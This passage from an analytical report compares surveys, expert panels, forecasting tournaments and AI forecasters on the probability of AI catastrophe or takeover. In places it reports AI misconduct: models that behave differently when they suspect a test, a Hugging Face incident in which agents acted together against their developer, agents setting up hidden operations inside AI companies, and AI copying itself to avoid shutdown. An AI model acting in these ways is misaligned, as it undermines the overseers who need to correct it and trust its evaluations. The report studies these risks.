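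A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make it look worse than it is. In a study described by Infobae, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six OpenAI models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models' reasoning mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of the test cases, compared with 5% to 24% of the real ones.

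The models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. The study covered only six models, and its test cases only roughly matched real work. Still, it suggests that test results can be wrong in either direction, so testers can't correct them simply by assuming that real behavior is worse.

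The alternative is to monitor models in use, often with a second AI that reads their actions and reasoning. Such monitoring is also getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties it depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

### Why these failures give neither a date nor a rate

Cotra expects leading agents will probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company within six months, by about the end of February 2027. She bases that date on expecting very rapid progress in capabilities, and it applies only to the first step in the path to takeover she describes. Someone who agreed with her about the agents' behavior but expected slower progress could put this step years later.

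The incidents also give little information about how often a failure would become irreversible. None of the 44 cases METR documented did. If each case had the same independent chance of becoming irreversible, 44 cases without such an outcome would rule out, at 95% confidence, only chances above about 6.6% per incident. The risk could therefore be negligible, or high enough to produce a disaster within the next few dozen failures. Even this loose limit applies only to systems like today's, which may have been unable to cause irreversible harm however they behaved. For AI capable of taking over, the chance that people could recover from a failure has to be estimated from arguments like those about Carlsmith's fifth step, on which Thorstad and Kokotajlo disagreed widely.

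## Surveys of AI researchers and safety specialists

Even with the available arguments and incidents, assessing the danger from powerful AI is largely a matter of judgment, and surveys show how much that judgment varies among people who work on AI. AI Impacts has run the longest series of these surveys, asking researchers nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

### The AI Impacts survey of December 2024

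For its latest survey, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading venues for AI research. Portfolio reports that 2,052 replied, about 10%, and that 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The results came out in September 2026, 21 months after the respondents answered, so the answers predate the Hugging Face incident and most of the recent growth in task time horizons.

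The median answer to the general question about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, which has no deadline, was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. The median had doubled since 2023, while the mean had risen by only about two percentage points. The doubling overstates the change, because people tend to give round numbers and a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few change their minds. Across the three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents in 2024 gave 10% or more. If two in every hundred had said 5% instead, the pooled median would have been below 10%.

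The answers also vary widely. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. Combined with the mean, these figures imply that the most worried quarter gave at least 37% on average. Their answers account for more than half of the mean, so the 18% figure mostly reflects that group's views rather than those of AI researchers in general.

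It isn't clear what outcomes the respondents were imagining. AI Impacts acknowledges that the question combines extinction with other outcomes that would effectively end humanity's prospects, and that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the answers. Some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind. A headline that reports the result as an 18% chance of extinction is therefore wrong.

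High estimates of the risk did not lead to agreement about what to do. When AI Impacts asked which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% of respondents chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Some may accept a sizable risk for the sake of the benefits, but many may also not have connected their answers about pace to their answers about risk.

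### Two arrival dates from the same researchers

In 2016, researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (machines better and cheaper than people at every task) by 2061. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reported nearly the same date, 2059. The date then dropped to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, also reported a 10% chance of reaching this milestone by 2027. Colbourn's rule is to plan by the 10% date, which would put the deadline next year.

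Since it began, the survey has shown a gap between this date and the one for automating every occupation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the 2016 round gave a 50% chance of automating all occupations within 122 years.

| Survey | Machines better at every task | Every occupation automatable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
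| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

If anything, the second date should be earlier than the first. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply could take over every occupation. Slow adoption by companies doesn't explain the gap, because the question is about what would be feasible. The group's answers contradict each other, though no individual's had to, because AI Impacts assigns people to one question or the other at random.

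The choice between the two dates matters for near-term predictions, because powerful AI is as likely as not to arrive within sixteen years if the first is right, but will probably arrive long after the mid-2040s if the second is. Both dates assume that nothing seriously disrupts scientific work. In a comment on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Joshua Blake advises against quoting either date alone and prefers a range of years to a single one. He adds that AI Impacts has to assume a shape for each person's probability curve before combining the curves, which could affect the result.

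### Why these answers give no twenty-year probability

AI Impacts has asked researchers for the chance of catastrophe within a hundred years, but not within twenty. The mean answer in 2023 was 14.4%. If that risk were spread evenly over the century, the chance of catastrophe in the first twenty years would be about 3%. If catastrophe instead came soon after machines outperformed humans at every task, perhaps half of the risk would fall by the mid-2040s, or about 7%. If it followed the automation of every occupation, the share would be much smaller. The researchers' answers are consistent with all three patterns.

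The 2024 mean of 18% already covers futures in which powerful AI comes very late or never. Multiplying it by the 50% chance of arrival by 2042, to get 9%, would therefore count the uncertainty about arrival twice.

In a separate question, respondents supposed that machines could already do every task better than people, then estimated the chance that the long-run effect on humanity would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The median was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The question had no deadline, and the three surveys give no separate estimate of how long the harm would take.

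Another question does cover a fixed period of thirty years, but it measures concern rather than probability. In 2024, 46% of respondents thought that a powerful AI with badly chosen goals deserved substantial or extreme concern over that period, and 83% thought the same of false information such as deepfakes. Someone can be extremely concerned about an outcome they consider unlikely, so the 46% can't be turned into a forecast.

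### Safety leaders, a Delphi panel and a recent poll

People who specialize in catastrophic risk give higher numbers. In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organizers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nobody gave less than 5%.

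The question did not mention AI, so although most attendees presumably had AI in mind, their answers could also include nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. One attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Another doubted that "permanent disempowerment" had a clear meaning, given how little control most people have over their lives today.

The median attendee expected a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, with AGI defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The latest date anyone gave was 2045. Much of the risk they saw therefore probably falls within the next twenty years, but the organizers didn't ask how much. Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give a higher risk, which is a reason not to multiply the group's averages. But the correlation was only −0.25, so the dates explain about 6% of the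 variation in risk estimates.

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues covers a short window, from late 2025 to late 2030, but sets a far lower threshold for catastrophe. Its 272 experts judged the risks in their own areas of expertise, estimating how likely each of five grades of harm was. A loss of $100 billion is enough to qualify for the top grade. The experts gave that grade a mean probability of 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and about 17% for misalignment, the risk closest to an AI takeover. The low threshold helps explain why even false information got 12.8%.

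These figures assume that governments and companies take no further precautions against AI risks. Assuming practical, cost-effective precautions, the experts lowered their estimates to 12% for dangerous capabilities and 9% for misalignment, though all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more. Saeri and colleagues described the precautions only briefly, so the experts may have pictured quite different policies.

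The experts put 18 risks at 10% or more, but Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the probability of at least one catastrophe by 2030. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, that probability would be 85%. If the catastrophes all occurred in the same futures, it could be as low as 21.5%, the largest single estimate. Saeri and colleagues warn that the outcomes are likely to be correlated, and they describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. In forecasting tournaments where a catastrophe had to kill about 800 million people, the probabilities by 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%.

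The most recent survey, by the news site Cybernews, is smaller and harder to interpret. It questioned 103 researchers online from 1 to 9 October 2026, after the Hugging Face incident and the public warnings that followed. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% found it very plausible that AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. But a "major risk" may not lead to catastrophe, and "very plausible" could mean 20% to one person and 80% to another. When asked about AI's long-term effect on humanity, 9.7% expected it to be extremely negative and 48.5% expected it to be good.

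| Survey | Respondents | What they judged | Window | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 2,778 researchers, split between versions | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Same survey | Same | Same | 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 researchers, split between versions | Same | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
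| Delphi study, late 2025 | 272 experts | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm | To late 2030 | 10% or more for 18 of 24 risks |
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | 59 summit attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | To 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Harvard event, March 2026 | 89 audience members | The AI Impacts outcome, if development is largely unimpeded | None | Mean 50.5% before the talk |
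| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 researchers | Self-improving AI as a major risk to humanity | Five years | "Very plausible" to 30.4% |

The two surveys with five-year windows cover milder or vaguer outcomes than the other surveys do, so they can't supply the missing near-term probability of extinction or takeover.

### Who answers

With only 10% of the invited researchers responding, the published results would exaggerate how worried researchers are if worried people were more likely to reply. After the 2023 survey, which had a 15% response rate, a critic commenting on Grace's post pointed out that some leading medical journals ask for at least 60%. The critic also reported that a computer science professor found the results inconsistent with what colleagues said.

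Paul Christiano answered by asking how big the bias could be. The calculation is simple in odds. If worried researchers are k times as likely to reply as others, then

true odds = odds among respondents ÷ k.

Roughly 40% of respondents had given at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Christiano estimated that the true share would be about 20% if worried researchers were three times as likely to reply. He considered a threefold difference implausible, since even the largest differences between groups, such as academics and industry staff, were about 1.5-fold. In 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. Correcting for a 1.5-fold difference lowers that share to 41%, which would be enough to bring the median back down to about 5%. Correcting for a threefold difference still leaves 26%.

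AI Impacts gives several reasons to think the bias from who chose to respond is small. Its 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and it paid respondents so that people with little interest in the subject would also take part. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit over the questions about extinction. People who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 5%, the same as everyone else.

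That last comparison is the most convincing, because people who have hardly thought about AI risk are unlikely to fill in a survey to raise the alarm about it. But it can't rule out bias from researchers ignoring the email because they find the subject silly. AI Impacts estimates from a tiny informal poll that about 10% of non-respondents may have skipped the survey because of their opinions. The critic suggested paying a smaller sample $100 each to raise the response rate, but Grace, who leads AI Impacts, replied that an earlier attempt at this had, if anything, lowered it.

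Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses to build its list. The survey's predicted arrival dates may be later as a result. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than the people at the companies. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to keep more and more of their best coding and research systems for internal use. If they are right, outside researchers will increasingly judge AI progress without seeing the most capable models. Company staff have their own biases, since they have chosen careers that depend on rapid progress.

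Self-selection is much stronger when people choose to attend an event. The Harvard audience surveyed in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* had come to hear Nate Soares talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, their mean estimate was 50.5%, and 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in 2024, and 70% of American voters did in 2023. Two years of AI progress may explain some of the difference, and only four of the 89 respondents in the audience were undergraduates.

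The safety leaders' survey also has a selection problem. One attendee objected that the organizers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them essays promoting those ideas, and then reported their agreement as the view of leaders in the field. The organizers acknowledged selecting attendees for their focus on existential risk, but said that many had probably answered before reading the essays and that their views varied widely. This answers the objection about the essays better than the one about the invitations. People who think the risk is 0.1% are unlikely to make it their career, so a median estimate of 25% among people who did is weak evidence that the risk is high.

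### Wording and round numbers

Estimates in AI Impacts' surveys depend heavily on how the question is worded. One of the three versions asks about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Loss of control is only one way AI could cause the outcome, so the probability for this version can't be higher than for the general one. Yet in 2023 its median was 10%, twice that of the general version. Naming a cause may make a disaster easier to imagine and therefore seem more likely. The 2022 survey by Zhang and colleagues worded the question about extremely bad outcomes slightly differently and had a median of 2%, compared with AI Impacts' 5%.

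AI Impacts agrees that experts' predictions are often inconsistent, and says this is why it asks the same question in several ways. It considers the estimates too unreliable to use as exact numbers, but good enough to refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. This is a reasonable defense, since medians of 2%, 5% and 10% all support that modest conclusion. However, a calculation of the risk by 2045 could differ fivefold depending on which median is used.

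Survey respondents who answer 5% may only mean "very unlikely". The Forecasting Research Institute's Ezra Karger and colleagues found in 2023 that one group's extinction estimates fell by nearly six orders of magnitude when people saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that someone who thinks the chance is one in a million, but feels they should enter a whole number, would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. It adds that nobody has yet replicated the result, and that people who have thought a lot about the subject give estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of people who haven't.

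The reply works well for the mean. Even if every 2024 answer below 10% really meant zero, the mean would fall by less than five percentage points, to no lower than 13%. The reply is weaker for the median, because nearly half of the answers are below 10% and any of them could be a vague way of saying "small". Joshua Blake therefore treats the 5–10% median as an upper bound on the typical researcher's real view. The Harvard poll offered seven ranges instead of asking people to type a number, but the lowest was "under 5%", which Soares and his co-author Greg Kestin counted as 2.5%. Someone who thought the risk was one in a million would therefore have been counted in the audience's mean as if they thought it was 2.5%.

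### Why experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind these numbers. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Two thirds were academics. About ten were AI safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship program in Cambridge in which Field took part. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5 and reported how well they knew certain technical terms.

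Respondents fell into two groups. The first sees AI as a controllable tool and tends to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off an AI that misbehaves, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. The second sees advanced AI as an agent that will come to protect itself and seek control. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI will seek power and whether people could stop it, which are also the two points on which Thorstad and Kokotajlo differed in their versions of Carlsmith's argument. Views on when AGI will arrive also matter, since 42% agreed that it is too far away to be worth worrying about.

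| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Overall, 77% of respondents agreed with the last statement and 43% with the first, so at least 20% agreed with both. A person can want researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously without having a high P(doom).

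Field found that the least worried people also knew the least about AI safety. Many had never heard the term "instrumental convergence", the usual name for the idea behind Carlsmith's argument that power helps with almost any goal. He reports that 21% had heard of it, although his own table implies that 37% knew at least a little about it. He concludes that communication about AI safety should first explain the basic concepts.

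Learning the arguments may make people more worried, but people who are already worried have more reason to read them. The link between familiarity and worry is also hard to interpret because Field's sample included so few safety researchers, and they were recruited through a safety program. The link looks weaker elsewhere. AI Impacts, whose sample was 25 times larger than Field's, found the same median risk estimate among people who had barely thought about the subject as among all respondents. Before the Harvard talk, people who knew the arguments well gave about the same estimates as people who didn't.

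After the talk and discussion, which lasted about an hour, the average estimate rose by 12 percentage points among people who had known only a little about the subject and by 3 points among those who had known a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even though the poll was anonymous, and another speaker might have moved them the other way. Still, estimates that change this much in an hour are closer to first impressions than to settled forecasts. Many of the answers to AI Impacts may also be closer to first impressions, since only about 10% of its 2023 respondents said they had thought a great deal about the effects of smarter-than-human machines.

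## Forecasting panels, tournaments and AI forecasters

Members of forecasting panels, unlike the researchers surveyed, estimate the probability of catastrophe by several fixed dates, and they usually spend much longer on each answer. Most of the published results come from the Forecasting Research Institute. It ran a tournament in 2022 and a structured debate in 2023, and it now runs a regular panel of people and a weekly panel of AI models.

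### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters, about half superforecasters and half experts on various global risks. Over four stages, they made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them, according to a summary Hadshar wrote with the Institute. The organizers gave prizes for good written arguments. The table shows the median forecasts for AI.

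| Outcome caused by AI | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans remain | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' probability of catastrophe is 35 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but less than six times for 2100. Both groups thought AI was much more likely to kill a tenth of humanity than to kill nearly everyone. One argument for this was that millions of people live in very remote places, and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach them.

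Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to pay the forecaster, so the organizers used **reciprocal scoring** for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would forecast, and they were scored on the accuracy of those predictions. The best-scoring fifth of the superforecasters gave a 1.82% chance of catastrophe by 2100, and the best-scoring fifth of the experts gave 3%, compared with 12% for all the experts.

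This could be a reason to trust the lower numbers, since people who do well at reciprocal scoring also seem to be more accurate on short-range questions. But the superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting one another, and they are a fairly small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together. Both groups predicted the experts' answers equally well. In addition, the top fifth of the experts was only five people.

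A survey after the tournament asked how likely extinction would be by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. The median rose from 0.225% without that assumption to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the experts. The assumption narrowed the gap between the groups only from about ninefold to sixfold, which suggests that they disagreed mostly about what happens after AGI exists.

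The superforecasters gave AI catastrophe a low probability, but when the organizers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, so their figures for 2030 in particular are now out of date.

### A debate that moved almost nobody

Some readers of the XPT results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the Institute tested this in April and May 2023 by bringing together 11 people who thought the risk was low and 11 who thought it was high. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had given less than a 1% chance of extinction in the XPT. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew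 AI well, whom the organizers expected to give more than a 10% chance.

Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued on an online forum and held one-on-one video calls in which each had to summarize the other's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Range after |
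|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The debate accounted for little of the small change in estimates. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them citing how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4. Five skeptics deliberately raised their estimates and four lowered them.

Catastrophe meant only extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left most people alive in a growing economy would not count. But the definition cannot explain most of the gap, because the groups also disagreed about how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median estimate was 32% among concerned participants and 1% among skeptics.

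The organizers had hoped to find **cruxes**, questions with answers by 2030 that would change people's minds about the risk by 2100. The participants and organizers came up with about 250 candidates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, the answer could be expected to reduce the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

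The effect is so small partly because people can expect the answer to a question to narrow the gap between them only if they disagree about what the answer will be. Suppose a concerned person puts the risk at 20% and a skeptic puts it at 1%, and both give the METR question a 20% chance of a "yes". The concerned person would move to 40% after a "yes" and 15% after a "no", and the skeptic to 3.4% or 0.4%. The gap between them would be 36.6 or 14.6 points, which averages 19 points when weighted by probability, the same as at the start. In the XPT, experts and superforecasters had often agreed about developments in the next few years while disagreeing about extinction.

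The skeptics and the concerned group also gave similar chances, 90% and 88%, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. Compared with the concerned group, the skeptics expected AI to take much longer to become far more capable than people in every domain and to develop dangerous goals less often. They also thought that killing everyone would remain hard and that society would respond better.

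The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or leave people very unhappy, and the skeptics gave 30%. The skeptics spread this risk over the whole millennium, while the concerned group put most of it before 2100. Many of the people who gave about a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe this century were therefore fairly pessimistic about AI in the long run.

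Some of the disagreement went beyond AI. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics wanted demonstrations.

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* argued that if a case fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records, it is probably not strong enough. This point has some merit, especially as the skeptics had little to lose by changing their minds. But the organizers chose the skeptics from people who still put the risk below 1% at the end of a tournament on these risks, so anyone who found the arguments persuasive was less likely to be in the group. Another commenter pointed out that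 people who predict a break with history have to explain how it would happen, which takes more steps than observing that it never has.

Because the skeptics prefer demonstrations, their views since July 2026 are more interesting than their views in 2023. The Hugging Face attack was a real case of AI agents acting together against their developer's wishes, though it was not the exact event in the METR question.

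### The expert panel of 2026

The Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, about a month before the Hugging Face attack, it asked them about catastrophe, using the 10% death threshold. The first row of the table gives the experts' overall medians. For the other rows, the experts assumed a particular pace of progress up to 2030.

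| Assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

With slow progress, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, while with rapid progress it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. On these medians, a panelist who became certain of rapid progress would raise their estimate only from 0.3% to 1% for 2030 and from 2% to 5% for 2050. This suggests that expecting powerful AI to come late is not the only reason the panel's estimates are low. Someone who thinks 1% and 5% are far too low has to disagree with the panel about how dangerous such AI would be, or how soon the deaths would follow.

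Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

The panel thinks such smaller disasters are likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, that a single AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happens, has an even chance of coming by 2035, so the overall chance by then is roughly a third. They most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure.

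If AI progress is rapid, the median expert also attributes about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI, compared with roughly 30% if progress is slow. Experts who gave AI a larger share argued that it is becoming part of almost every other danger, making it hard to imagine a future pandemic or war without it. The figures for AI therefore cover more than cases in which AI itself turns on people.

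### The panel's arrival dates

In April and May 2026, the panel forecast when AGI would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI for this question as a commercially available system that beats nine out of ten professionals at 90% or more of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

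The headline date of 2050 is a median that assumes AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance of that and, if it happens, a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of about 20%, 40% and 60%. On these figures, the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a conditional median of 2047.

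Dividing the panel's chance of catastrophe by its chance of AGI gives a rough conditional risk of 5% for 2050 (2% divided by 40%) and 6% for 2100 (5% divided by 80%). These figures show only the general size of the risk, because they are ratios of group medians from two surveys and some catastrophes would not need AGI. They are close to the 8% implied by Carlsmith's 2021 estimates. The experts' estimate of 10% for 2100 after rapid progress is higher, which fits the argument that early arrival is more dangerous.

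The AGI question counts AGI as having arrived when more than half of the panel agrees that it exists, so panelists are partly predicting each other's opinions. A similar design caused confusion in 2025, when panelists predicted which description of AI progress their colleagues would choose in 2030. On average, they expected 23% of the panel to choose rapid progress. That does not mean they saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, because someone could be sure that exactly 23% of the panel will choose it. After readers pointed out the problem, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report and the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

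The panel's dates look late compared with recent measurements. In the same survey, experts expected that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete tasks of up to 3.4 hours 80% of the time on METR's tests. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported a model at 3.1 hours.

### AI models as forecasters

Since September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute has also published forecasts made entirely by AI. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which takes the median of forecasts from four leading models. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Every week each model searches the web and gives probabilities with a short explanation, according to the Institute's project page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

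| Deaths of at least 10% of humanity | Within 12 months | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| From any cause | 0.04% | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |

The models' probability for 2050 is three times that of the human experts, though the models differ, with Opus 5 giving 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra 7.5%. Each model's probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4 under the assumption that progress over the next six months would be faster than the model had forecast. That increase would bring the group's figure to roughly 0.7%.

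AIRO separately forecasts the disempowerment of humanity by AI, an outcome that LEAP's death count cannot measure. The headline figures are for deaths, however, so they are not directly comparable with Christiano's 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within a year. His figure is 400 times the models' figure for mass death over about the same period.

AIRO also covers smaller harms, with thresholds such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, sees this as an advantage because people can observe smaller losses and may learn from them about larger risks. If AI forecasters are badly wrong about ordinary AI accidents over the next few years, that would be a good reason to distrust their figures for 2050.

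### How far to trust them

On questions resolved within a few months, AI forecasters are now about as good as the best human forecasters. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in another summer contest a team of ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots, but by a margin far too small to be significant.

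The benchmark result has weaknesses. The Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on newer questions. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells human superforecasting, objects that this compares improving machines with people who stopped taking part two years ago. On the benchmark's market questions, forecasters also receive the current price from a prediction platform. In August, *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that no forecaster reliably beat the price it had received, and 442 did worse. An AI can therefore do well on these questions by staying close to other people's forecasts. This strategy is much less useful for predicting a catastrophe in 2050, for which there is no well-tested price.

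A larger doubt, for superforecasters as much as for AI, is whether skill on short-range questions carries over to long-range ones. In the forecasting project where many superforecasters proved themselves, the average question was open for 214 days. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, suggests that short-range forecasters may learn habits that fail over decades, such as assuming that things will change more slowly than people think. Research cited by Rosenberg and colleagues found that experts' 25-year forecasts beat simple extrapolation on at least some political questions, though they were much less accurate than two-year forecasts.

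AI developers can improve their forecasters by testing them on past events with the outcomes hidden and correcting the mistakes, but there are no past AI catastrophes to test them on. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that models did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") when the Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to thought the models were still behind the top superforecasters on such questions. Alexander also notes that the best human and AI forecasters keep underestimating AI progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it did.

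That error matters a great deal for AIRO, because a forecaster who expects AI to progress too slowly will probably underestimate the probability of an early catastrophe. The effect may be limited, though, since assuming rapid progress only about triples the human experts' figure for 2030, compared with making no assumption about progress.

The models may also be repeating what people have published. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models without web access the AI Impacts question about extinction or disempowerment, with no deadline. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the middle 90% of human researchers. The models mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely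 to be independent judgments.

AIRO's models do more research and answer more exact questions, but they can find the same published estimates. Their figures of 0.47%, 6% and 12.3% are close to the 0.35%, 5% and 12% that AI experts gave in the XPT four years earlier. This may be a coincidence, and the models could also have found LEAP's lower figures. Still, it would be a mistake to treat AIRO's figures as independent confirmation of the experts' view.

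Evidence suggests that AI models can imitate expert panels very well. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) used models to replace the members of Delphi studies. In one comparison, the AI panel came closer to a human panel than two human panels came to each other. This makes AI a cheap way to find out what experts would probably say, but it doesn't show that the experts are right.

Kauk found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher risk estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Copying doesn't obviously explain this pattern. However, newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, and longer reasoning hardly changed the estimates.

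### Yearly hazards

Because the panels give probabilities for three dates, it is possible to work out an average hazard rate for each period between them. If the probability of catastrophe rises from P₁ to P₂ over n years, the average hazard is

h = ln((1 − P₁) / (1 − P₂)) / n.

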